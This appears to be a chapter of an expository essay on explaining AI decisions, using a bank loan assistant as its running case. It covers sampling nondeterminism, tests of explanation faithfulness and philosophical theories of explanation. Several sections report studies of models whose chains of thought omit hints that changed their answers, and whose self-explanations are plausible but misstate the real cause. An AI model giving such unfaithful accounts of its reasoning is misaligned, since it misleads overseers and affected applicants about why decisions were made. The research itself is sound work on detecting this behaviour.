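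Rounding also affects sampled text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of processor and found that the differences between processors were negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the softmax formula, in which a small shift $\delta$ in the score difference between two replies changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$ at temperature 1. The change is 0.20$\delta$ when $p$ is 0.73 but only 0.01$\delta$ when $p$ is 0.99. The bank's two replies are both in the sensitive range. In the applicant's run, "declined" led by 0.3 once the noise was added, which is presumably too much for rounding to reverse. But in a letter of several hundred tokens, the margin could be smaller at any of them.

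Engineers can prevent these differences with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 replies in its test were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang built on this work, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such kernels.

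Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed removes only the randomness of sampling, while batch-invariant serving deals with the numerical differences. The bank needs both to replay the applicant's request reliably. It may also need the same hardware and software versions, because batch-invariant kernels can give different results on a different processor. A bank that upgrades its servers could lose the ability to replay old refusals.

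*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) considers another remedy, training the model further to widen the margin between the top scores. This might make future replies more stable, but it would produce a different model from the one that declined the applicant. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference and treats variation between outputs as worth keeping. An investigator can keep that variation and still reproduce a particular output, using many seeds to measure the odds and the saved seed to replay one draw.

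### What the bank can tell the applicant

If the bank can still run the same system, it can run her form repeatedly with each document and report that the new one raised the chance of a refusal from about 38% to 73%. This explains the odds without requiring the original seed, although an outside auditor would have to consider how many runs it could afford. The bank would still not be justified in writing "without the new document, we would have referred you", because that would be false for between 15% and 52% of the customers declined with the new document.

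To make that claim about her, the bank needs the saved seed or noise, the sampling code, and a server that reproduces the original calculation closely enough. It should first replay her request unchanged. If the reply is not "declined", the bank has failed to recreate her run and cannot rely on a replay with the old document either. If the unchanged replay matches and swapping in the old document gives "referred", the bank has explained her particular draw.

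If the supplier has since retired the model and the bank saved no scores, new runs would measure a different system's odds. The bank could then tell her which document the assistant had retrieved, but not whether that document affected her chances or her result.

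## How can one test whether an explanation is true, including the system's own?

The bank could also ask its assistant why it declined the applicant rather than referring her. Suppose the assistant answers that she left the income field blank. That answer would leave out what made the difference, though most customers would accept it. The bank's replays showed that the assistant refers the same application, with the income field still blank, when it retrieves the old policy document.

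An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Language models learn from human text, which is full of people's reasons, so they can produce a plausible explanation of almost anything. Faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to compare the explanation with.

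### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Researchers avoid this problem with a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well an explanation helps someone predict what the system would output for edited versions of the input. The assistant's answer does badly on this test because anyone who believed it would expect a refusal for every blank form, and would be wrong about forms processed with the old document. The explanation "The new document says to decline incomplete forms, and the old one said to refer them" leads to the right prediction with either document.

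People can often predict a system's output without any explanation, so the test has to measure improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, meaning that they remove 30% of the errors. A negative gain means that they mislead.

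The edits have to stay close to the original input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues borrow an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the edited question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not cover.

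A good score also doesn't show how the model arrived at its explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every behavioural test even if its explanation wasn't based on the internal cause of the output. For instance, the model might read the conversation afterwards and guess, as an outsider would. If the guess were right, this would make little difference to the applicant, but it matters more to a developer who hopes to rely on a model's self-reports where no test is possible.

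### An automated investigation

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for explanations that pass such tests. Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
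3. **Investigate.** Have an agent test possible causes in 5 to 15 prompt-editing experiments, each with a fresh batch of responses.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

The yes/no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent cannot redefine the behaviour to suit its theory. The investigations used for evaluation cost about $1.90 each, not counting running the model under study.

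One investigation concerned a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

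The agent also tested other explanations. Removing all the surrounding code left the error rate at about 93%, so the context did not cause the error. Changing only one of the two names nearly always eliminated it. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the model was wrong about 57% of the time, and with `range` and `offset`, about 20%. Adding a comment that stated what each parameter did lowered the error rate only to 73%. Gemma evidently relied on names that suggested a range, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly in the same response.

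Karvonen and colleagues judge truth by the experiments rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete. From each investigation they take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. With 30 responses per batch, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but an edit with a real effect of 20 points could easily end up among the false claims.

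### Activation readers gave no better predictions

Researchers can use these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a claim about Gemma, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each score below is the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

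| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when the agents predicted the behaviour of a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when they could make more calls.

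The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what an agent could see in the transcript.

Some of the autoencoder's texts were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming site and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a different tool's default setting. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

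The same kinds of tools have done well in audits of secretly trained models. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret shows up as a concept that is not in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect.

They acknowledge several limits. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. The findings are therefore not evidence against activation patching. The test is also a stand-in for the cases where such tools would be most useful. Anyone who can query the model can try an edit and see its effect, but no simple edit would settle whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and did not mention it. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some edits may have unpredictable effects.

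Language models can sometimes guess the cause of a behaviour from a description alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find a cause, including the unexpected Russian replies. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. Activation readers are often defended as a source of ideas for others to test, but if these results are typical, candidate causes are easy to come up with, and an explainer mostly needs help choosing between them.

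### Hints that the model does not mention

Many systems now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to explain the answer, and researchers have mainly tested whether it does by adding hints to questions. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it, because the hint made the difference between the answer the system gave (the fact) and the one it would otherwise have given (the foil).

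In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a supposed expert's suggestion could sway models even when their stated reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness.

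Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints based on a user's opinion 53.9% of the time and hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time.

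A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The gap may instead arise because a short answer omits most of what a long chain of thought contains, and because a keyword search may also count passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

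The percentages also depend on the grading method. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and two of them agreed little more than they would have by chance on hints from a user's opinion. A gap of a few points between two models in different studies is therefore little evidence that the models differ.

A model can also cite an influence that did not change the output. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 another model's verdicts on personal disputes and asked why that model had reached each one. In each dispute, the user had given an opinion before the verdict. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, even when the verdict would have been the same without it. Its explanations therefore identified every case in which the opinion had changed the verdict, but did not distinguish those cases from the rest.

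Planted hints are artificial, and current models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

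### A more favourable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured whether a model's explanations help predict its judgments. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's judgment on a similar case that differed in one or two features.

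The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors come from random variation in the answers. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude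 Opus 4.5 did much the same.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Predictions got slightly worse, with the gain falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but explanations from a model with no inside knowledge still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

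Karvonen and colleagues got a less favourable result with a similar test. Explanations by two untrained Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked about routine judgments on tidy records, while CHIVE selects strange behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. If they are right, a system explains itself less well when it behaves unexpectedly, which is when people mostly ask for explanations.

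### Training a model to explain itself

Perhaps models explain themselves poorly because nobody has trained them to do it well. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) run a model with and without a hint, then ask a second model to read the chain of thought and predict the answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then makes the model more likely to reason like the rewritten version and less likely to reason like the original. This training aims only to make the model honest about the hint, so the model may still defer to hints such as a professor's opinion as much as before.

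To avoid rewarding a model that blames the hint every time, Hase and Potts score

$$\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. If the chain of thought always attributes the answer to the hint, recall could be 1, but specificity and the score would both be 0.

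Training raised the score by about 35 points out of 100, but it improved predictions by only 2 points on a broader set of related questions without planted hints. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints against an answer rather than for it. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence, but a customer could ask about any kind.

Karvonen and colleagues used a wider range of training examples. They trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about the models' own behaviour, each labelled "yes" or "no". The models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they had not seen, including some with prompts from a different source, and scored close to Claude Opus 4.8 on the same claims.

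They also improved on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Before training, the smaller model always answered "yes" when asked whether removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still missed most of the opinions that had mattered.

This success did not depend on inside knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained one small model on another's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training. They caution that a model's advantage in predicting itself might appear only with more data, and earlier experiments with hints gave conflicting results about whether this advantage exists.

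Training models to write explanations worked less well than training them to answer "yes" or "no". The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A bank that trained its assistant this way might therefore get explanations that were more persuasive and less reliable, at least for unusual cases.

### Letting the model propose the edit

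Models can also explain themselves by writing their own counterfactual edits. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such edits using datasets with very few features. This let them ask a model about every combination, such as every age with every education level, and find exactly where its answer changed.

When seven models were asked for any edit that would reverse a prediction about someone's income, about 97% of the edits worked, but most changed much more than necessary. On a similar task with house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on incomes fell to 36% because they now changed too little. Even then, no model found the smallest working edit in more than a third of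 cases on any dataset.

For the loan applicant who needed an income of 37.5, the first kind of answer would be "if you earned 500". That is true, but she would learn almost nothing about the decision from it. The second kind would be "if you earned 31", which sounds more useful but is false.

The mistakes were not due to an unstable boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the prediction question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of the failed edits did not work under any of the wordings. The models also showed little sign of trying out an edit before proposing it. The study only tested models from 2025 and earlier, but the more capable ones did no better.

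Kalyvas and colleagues found a clearer benefit from model size. In their test on film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own classification with about 4% of its edits and the largest with 89%. The task probably explains much of the difference between the studies. To make a review positive, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and nearly any reader would agree on the effect. It is not as obvious where an income threshold lies. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that their faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good record on one task is weak evidence about another.

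### Supplying the fact that was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests an explanation that is already contrastive. A model chooses among several candidates with short profiles, then names one it rejected and what that profile lacked. If that lack was why the model rejected the candidate, adding the missing fact should make the model more likely to choose that candidate.

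In one item, Rastogi asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year of death and asked again in a fresh conversation. (The sentence came from another film's profile and was false of this one, but the explanation had cited only the missing information.) The model now chose *The Hole in the Wall*.

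That alone would prove little, because any added sentence might draw attention to a profile. Rastogi therefore ran four more versions of each item, always choosing the most likely token to avoid randomness from sampling.

| Added sentence | Profile that received it | Llama's choice in this item |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Unchanged |
| The missing fact | The rejected candidate | Switched to it |
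| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | The rejected candidate | Unchanged |
| The missing fact | A candidate the model had not mentioned | Unchanged |
| The irrelevant sentence | The candidate it had not mentioned | Unchanged |

The main experiment had three parts. The first used three models and four candidates per question, the second used three other models, and the third used the first three models again with six candidates. To compare two versions, Rastogi counted the items in which only the first version's added sentence led the model to choose the edited candidate, and those in which only the second's did. The odds ratio is the ratio of these two counts. He adjusted the p-values for the twelve comparisons he made.

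| Comparison | Part | Switched only with the first | Switched only with the second | Odds ratio | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | First | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| The same | Second | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| The same | Third | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | First | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.243 |
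| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected candidate against the same sentence at the unmentioned one | Third | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26) supports the models' stated reasons, and the result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect is smaller than the ratio suggests, because the ratio is based only on the 32 items, out of about 380, where the two sentences had different results.

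Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect the effect at the candidate that the model had not mentioned. That comparison failed the correction in the first part and passed it in the third only because of one model. The same irrelevant sentence shifted the choice more when added to the rejected candidate than when added elsewhere, and this result, the strongest of all, has nothing to do with reasons. The rejected candidate is presumably the runner-up, so almost any disturbance may change the choice. An investigator who added the missing fact without also testing the irrelevant sentence would have mistaken some of these switches for proof that the stated reason was true.

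The two sentences also differed in other ways, including how naturally they read in their new place, where the irrelevant ones did worse. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

A programming error could have made the evidence look stronger. In 17.1% of the checkable replies, the simple text-matching rule used to find the model's choice returned a candidate the model had rejected, typically because the model named its choice first and then what it had ruled out. Six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction with the faulty rule, but only four did after it was repaired.

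Some stated reasons could be checked without an experiment. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the model's specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

### Using the system's answer

On this evidence, a system's answer to "why?" is a candidate explanation. It is often better than no explanation, but usually not much better than what another capable model would infer from the same conversation. The favourable results come from routine judgments, in which a model can describe the pattern it generally follows. A surprising output may be an exception to that pattern, in which case describing the pattern is misleading. Neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning was a reliable sign of faithfulness.

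The bank can still use its assistant's explanation, as long as it tests that explanation. It should ask more than once, because a model's explanations, like its outputs, can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). It should also ask after the decision is made. Requesting an explanation along with the decision can change the decision, and the bank would then be explaining one that the applicant never received.

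Suppose that over 30 attempts the assistant mentions the blank field 22 times, the new policy document 6 times and her credit history twice. These counts show which reasons the assistant tends to give but don't measure which one caused the refusal. The bank should test all three, and any others its staff can think of. To test the document, the bank needs to compare refusal rates with the new and old versions, and also run a batch that keeps the new document but replaces unrelated text of similar length. If the rate falls from 73% to 38% with the old document but stays near 73% in that batch, the bank has good evidence that the new document contributed to the refusal, even though the assistant mentioned it in only a fifth of its attempts.

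## How does an adequate explanation depend on what the audience already knows?

Once the bank knows what made the difference, it still has to decide what to tell each person who asks. Suppose the bank uses a simpler system than the one described so far. It declines an application if the income field is blank or the customer's file shows a default, meaning an earlier loan she failed to repay. It refers every other application to an officer, and none of its decisions involve chance. One applicant left the income field blank and has no default on file.

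An engineer, an auditor and the applicant herself all ask why the system declined her rather than referring her.

| Asker | Already knows | What the reply has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | She left the income field blank | The rule: the system declines forms with no income figure |
| Engineer | The rule | The fact: her income field was blank |
| Outside auditor | Neither | Both the rule and the fact |

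The answer "Her income field was blank" is true whoever asks, and it is enough for the engineer, but the auditor still needs to know why a blank field should matter. Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that what counts as an explanation depends on the existing knowledge it is meant to improve.

### Gärdenfors on explanation and belief

Peter Gärdenfors held in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) that an adequate explanation depends on what the audience already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow his example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing, in *Causes and Explanations* (2008). Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear where he worked.

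Gärdenfors expressed the idea in probabilities. Let $\Pr$ stand for the asker's present beliefs, and $\Pr^-$ for the beliefs she would hold if she did not yet know the outcome $\varphi$. A fact $X$ explains $\varphi$ to her if

$$\Pr(\varphi)=1,\qquad 0<\Pr(X)<1,\qquad \Pr^-(\varphi\mid X)>\Pr^-(\varphi).$$

She is certain of the outcome but unsure whether $X$ is true, and $X$ would have made the outcome seem more likely to her.

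Suppose the engineer knows that 10% of forms have a blank income field and that 5% of customers have a default on file, independently of each other. Before he hears about the refusal, he puts its probability at 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Hearing about it raises his probability that the field was blank from 10% to 69%, so he still doesn't know for certain that it was blank. Knowing that the field was blank would have raised his probability of a refusal from 14.5% to 100%. The blank field therefore meets all three conditions.

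Halpern and Pearl object that the conditions confuse correlation with causation. Under these conditions, a falling barometer would explain the rain to anyone who had not looked at the barometer, because learning that it fell makes rain more likely. The conditions also accept answers that restate the outcome, such as "She left the field blank and the system declined her," which makes the refusal certain only by including it.

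### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replace the rise in probability with causation. They use the structural causal models that Miller later used for contrastive explanation, and they represent an asker's knowledge by the set $K$ of all the situations that she considers possible. Suppose for now that she knows the causal model $M$, which for the bank is the rule. The situations in $K$ then differ only in their circumstances, written $u$. A fact, or a combination of facts, $X=x$ explains $\varphi$ relative to $K$ if it meets four conditions:

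- **EX1.** The outcome occurs in every situation the asker considers possible: $(M,u)\models\varphi$ for every $u$ in $K$.
- **EX2.** Wherever $X=x$ is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome. This must hold for every $u$ in $K$ with $(M,u)\models X=x$.
- **EX3.** No smaller combination of facts satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** The asker does not already know whether $X=x$ is true: $(M,u)\models\neg(X=x)$ for some $u$ in $K$, and $(M,u')\models X=x$ for some other $u'$ in $K$.

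A sufficient cause here is an actual cause under Miller's definition, except that it may include superfluous parts. EX2 rules out the barometer reading as an explanation of the rain, because forcing the needle up would not stop the rain. EX3 rules out explanations that include superfluous parts.

The engineer knows the rule and knows that the system declined the applicant, so he considers three situations possible.

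| Income field | Default on file | Is the blank field a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | No | Yes |
| Blank | Yes | Yes, and so is the default |
| Filled in | Yes | No, because the field was not blank |

In the middle row, either cause would have been enough alone. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a forest fire set by two arsonists, where either match would have been enough to burn down the forest. Each match still counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if the other arsonist had stayed at home. So the blank field is a cause wherever it occurs in the table, and the engineer cannot tell whether it occurred. The blank field meets all four conditions.

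Unfortunately, so does "she had a default on file", which is false. The definition depends only on what the asker thinks possible. Halpern and Pearl note that a requirement that the explanation be true is easy to add, and the bank obviously should add it.

Now suppose the system declined people only when the field was blank and there was also a default. The engineer could work out both facts from the refusal alone, so $K$ would contain just one situation and nothing could satisfy EX4. On this definition, the refusal has no explanation for him, by which Halpern and Pearl mean that he already knows why it happened. They apply the same reasoning to paresis. A doctor who knows how the disease develops can infer from the diagnosis that the patient has had syphilis, and so does not need the paresis explained.

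### When the asker does not know the rule

For the applicant and the auditor, $K$ has to include more than one possible rule. The system might decline blank forms, or it might ignore the income field and decline loans above some limit. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by giving an explanation two parts, $(\psi, X=x)$. The formula $\psi$ narrows down the possible rules by describing how the system works. The fact $X=x$ then has to be a sufficient cause in every remaining situation where it is true.

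This gives the right result for the auditor. "Her income field was blank" is not an adequate explanation for him on its own, because under some of the rules he thinks the system might use, the size of the loan caused the refusal. Adding "the system declines forms with no income figure" eliminates those rules.

The applicant is harder to fit in. The pair she needs is the same as the auditor's, and the bank would only have to state the half she is missing. But the general definition keeps EX4 as it was, so the fact in the pair must be one the asker is unsure of, and she is quite sure that she left the field blank. By the letter of the definition, then, the pair is no explanation for her, even though she is in the same position as the person who knew about Mr. Johansson's job and not about asbestos. The obvious repair is to require only that she not already know the pair as a whole. (EX4 also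 lay behind the defect that McAreavey and Liu found in Miller's definition.)

### Partial explanations

Often the bank can give only part of the explanation, or wants to keep a letter short. Halpern and Pearl define the goodness of a partial explanation as the probability that the cited fact was a cause, given that the fact is true and the outcome occurred. In their example, Victoria has a tan, and the explanation offered is that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. This is not a full explanation, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have got the tan at a salon. If the asker thinks it 90% likely, given the tan and the holiday, that the islands were sunny, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

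A second measure, explanatory power, is the probability that the fact would cause the outcome, as judged by someone who does not yet know the outcome.

The two can differ when the bank's system uses the policy documents again. Suppose it retrieves the new document half the time and the old one otherwise. It declines a blank form if it retrieves the new document, and it always declines a customer with a default, which 20% of customers have. Of every 100 blank forms, it declines the 50 for which it retrieves the new document, plus 10 for which it retrieves the old document but finds a default. The engineer knows all this and is told only that the applicant's field was blank.

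- The goodness of that answer is 50/60, or 0.83.
- Its explanatory power is 50/100, or 0.5.
- Gärdenfors's version of explanatory power would be 60/100, or 0.6, because he also counts the ten customers whose default was the real cause.

"The field was blank and the assistant retrieved the new document" has a goodness and a power of 1, but the engineer was less likely to guess it in advance because it includes more conditions. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to settle this tension between an explanation's power and its probability. They reject the approach, then dominant in AI research, of choosing the most probable explanation. Oxygen is extremely likely to be present at any forest fire, but learning that it was present would hardly change anybody's expectation of a fire. Under the same approach, a bank could explain a rejection by telling the customer that it had received the application,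 which the customer would already expect.

### Explaining as part of a conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton reached a similar view by studying how people talk. In *Conversational processes and causal explanation* (1990), he argued that explaining is part of a conversation and follows the usual rules of conversation, which he took from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, keep to what is relevant, say enough but not too much, and be clear. Finding the causes is a separate, earlier step. The speaker then picks the causes that the listener needs and does not already know.

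Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that supports Hilton. Participants read a report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school, which covered both his character and the circumstances of the fight. They then had to explain the assault to another person, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants tended to cite causes they thought the listener had not heard about.

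Hilton's account also explains the applicant's case better than EX4 does. If the bank writes "we declined you because you left the income field blank", she already knows that she left it blank, but she learns from the word "because" that it mattered. She will assume that the bank is saying something relevant and infer a rule. She may infer the wrong one, for example that the system declines forms with any blank field.

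### What the audience wants to do

Two people who know the same things can still need different explanations. If a bank's AI system declines two applicants under a rule that rejects forms with no income figure, knowing the rule would be enough for an applicant who wants to apply again. An applicant who wants to file a complaint may also need to know who wrote the rule and whether the bank applies it to everyone.

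*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022), a paper on medical AI, defines explainability relative to an audience. Roughly, something is explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purposes require. On this definition, explainability depends on who is explaining to whom and for what purpose, so it isn't a fixed property of a model, like its size. The paper applies the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover consciousness, where doctors, families and developers could want very different things from an explanation.

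Their framework also reveals some disagreements. If a bank's lawyers call a system explainable and its customers disagree, the two groups may agree on every fact but differ over what the explanations are for.

### The case for explanations that do not depend on the hearer

Other philosophers think that all this confuses explaining with telling people things. Christopher Pincock's *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out invariantism, the view that context plays no substantial role in deciding what is a genuine explanation. Pincock accepts that there are many kinds of explanation, but he thinks that most apparent dependence on context comes from people asking about different contrasts, and that context matters little once someone has stated both the fact and the foil.

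The invariantist has a strong case against Halpern and Pearl in particular. If the sentence "the system declined her rather than referring her because her income field was blank" is true, it stays true after the engineer reads it, though by EX4 it then stops being an explanation for him. Halpern and Pearl know that this conflicts with how people speak, since we say "Aha! That explains it" about something we have just learned. They answer that the fact explains the outcome relative to what the speaker knew a moment earlier. It seems simpler to say that the fact explained the outcome all along and the speaker has only now found out.

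Their definition even contains most of what the invariantist wants. Whether $X=x$ is a cause in a given situation depends on the model and the circumstances, not on anyone's beliefs. The asker's knowledge only determines which situations to check and which causes to leave out because the asker already knows them. An invariantist could keep the causal part as the definition of explanation and treat the rest as advice on how to communicate one.

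This objection seems right about truth, because who receives the letter cannot affect whether the blank field made the difference. But a true explanation can still be useless to the person who asked for it, and the invariantist needs to explain why the engineer's answer doesn't help the auditor. Hilton's division between finding causes and choosing which to mention largely reconciles the two views, since only the choice depends on the audience.

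The dispute matters for how a bank should keep its records. If the truth of an explanation is independent of the audience, the bank can write down everything it has established about the refusal and base each letter on that record. Anyone with access to the record can then check whether a letter is accurate, and the applicant's letter should never contradict the auditor's. If an explanation were simply whatever helped a particular audience, the letter could be checked only against the reader's satisfaction, and customers are easily satisfied, as the assistant's plausible answer about the blank field showed.

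### Tailoring that misleads

A letter can also mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose another applicant left the income field blank and has forgotten that she has a default on file. "We declined you because you left the income field blank" gives a genuine cause by Halpern and Pearl's definition, but when she fills in the field and applies again, the bank refuses her again. McDonnell's applicant with the short employment contract had the same problem. The bank went wrong by choosing the cause that she would find easiest to accept. Considering what she knows would have helped, because she has forgotten the default.

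Vague lists can also mislead. Banks often write that they declined somebody because of "incomplete information or credit history". Halpern and Pearl exclude either-or explanations from their definition, partly because allowing them would have an absurd consequence. EX4 would rule out a list of every possible cause, because it tells the asker nothing, but would accept the same list with one item removed, which is hardly more informative.

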